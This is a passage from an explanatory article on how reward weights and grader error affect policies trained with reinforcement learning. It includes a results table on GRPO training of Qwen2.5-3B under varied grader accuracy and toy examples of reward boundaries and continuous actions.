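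The same weight can also have different effects under different algorithms. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) trained models to call software tools with inputs in the right language. Multiplying the reward by 1.5 or 3 on the tokens that mattered most improved training with GRPO but destabilized it with PPO.

Some researchers no longer keep the weights fixed. *SAW* (2026) argues that models learn different objectives at different times, which a fixed weighted sum ignores, and that objectives the model has nearly mastered add noise to training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusted the weights on accuracy, clarity and conciseness during training and got better trade-offs than with fixed weights. The weight on accuracy kept growing, which the paper attributes to accuracy being harder to learn. Only the final weights would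 matter for an exact optimizer, but they leave out most of what shaped the behavior of a model trained this way.

### Crossing zero

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest language model test of a predicted boundary, in which the errors of an automatic grader were varied. Let J be the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An answer's average reward is then a constant, plus J if the answer is correct, so J acts as a weight on correctness. The boundary is at J = 0, where correct and wrong answers receive the same average reward.

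In the researchers' simplified mathematical model of GRPO, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero for any positive J and rises to 100% for any negative J, and the size of J affects only how fast this happens. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

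| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

Results improve gradually as J rises above zero, although the simplified model predicts the same final accuracy for every positive J. Training lasted only 1,410 steps, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where accuracy would have settled with longer training. Below zero, performance collapsed from 13.4% to 0.16%. This is the closest result in these studies to a sudden change, but Rad and colleagues tested no settings between −0.1 and 0. They note that answers cut off for being too long earned no reward, which may have made the effective J lower than intended. With a KL penalty, their model predicts a smooth shift instead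 of a jump.

### Do theorems about exact optima still apply?

We may learn little about language models from these theorems, because nobody trains a language model to an exact optimum. The maze example supports this concern. Suppose two training runs like the one for Louis use proxy hay weights of 0.59 and 0.61. The first ends up always choosing location 3, and the second always choosing location 1. But if both stop at the first turn, their chances of choosing each location differ by less than two percentage points.

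The boundary still determines which policy each run moves toward, so the two trained policies grow further apart as training continues. Two sets of reward weights that show no difference in behavior after a short run may still produce different behavior after a long one. Predicting a trained model's behavior from its reward weights therefore requires even more information than predicting an exact optimizer's, including the starting model, the algorithm and the length of training.

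None of these experiments shows whether trained language models change behavior suddenly at a predicted boundary. To test this directly, researchers could train several models at each of a series of closely spaced weights on both sides of the boundary and check whether the change becomes steeper with longer training.

### Continuous actions

The regions also depend on the number of actions being finite, but a robot arm or a car has a continuous range of actions. Xu proves that if every state has only one best action, for a given reward and all rewards close to it, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward.

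Suppose a guinea pig could choose any mixture of hay and carrot for which hay² + carrot² = 1. The best mixture is proportional to the weights. As the hay weight rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the amount of hay rises from 0.82 to 0.84 and carrot falls from 0.57 to 0.54. Any change in the ratio of the weights changes the best mixture, so the margin is zero at every weight, but a small change in the weights has only a small effect.

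The best diet changes smoothly with the reward weights because the achievable set has a curved edge. Randomizing in the original maze also gives a continuous range of average diets, but that set has straight edges, so the best diet still jumps.

Jumps can also occur with continuous actions if there are two separate best choices. A car approaching an obstacle can steer left or right by any amount, but driving straight ahead would cause a crash. If a small change in the weights makes the right side slightly better than the left, the best steering angle jumps from left to right.
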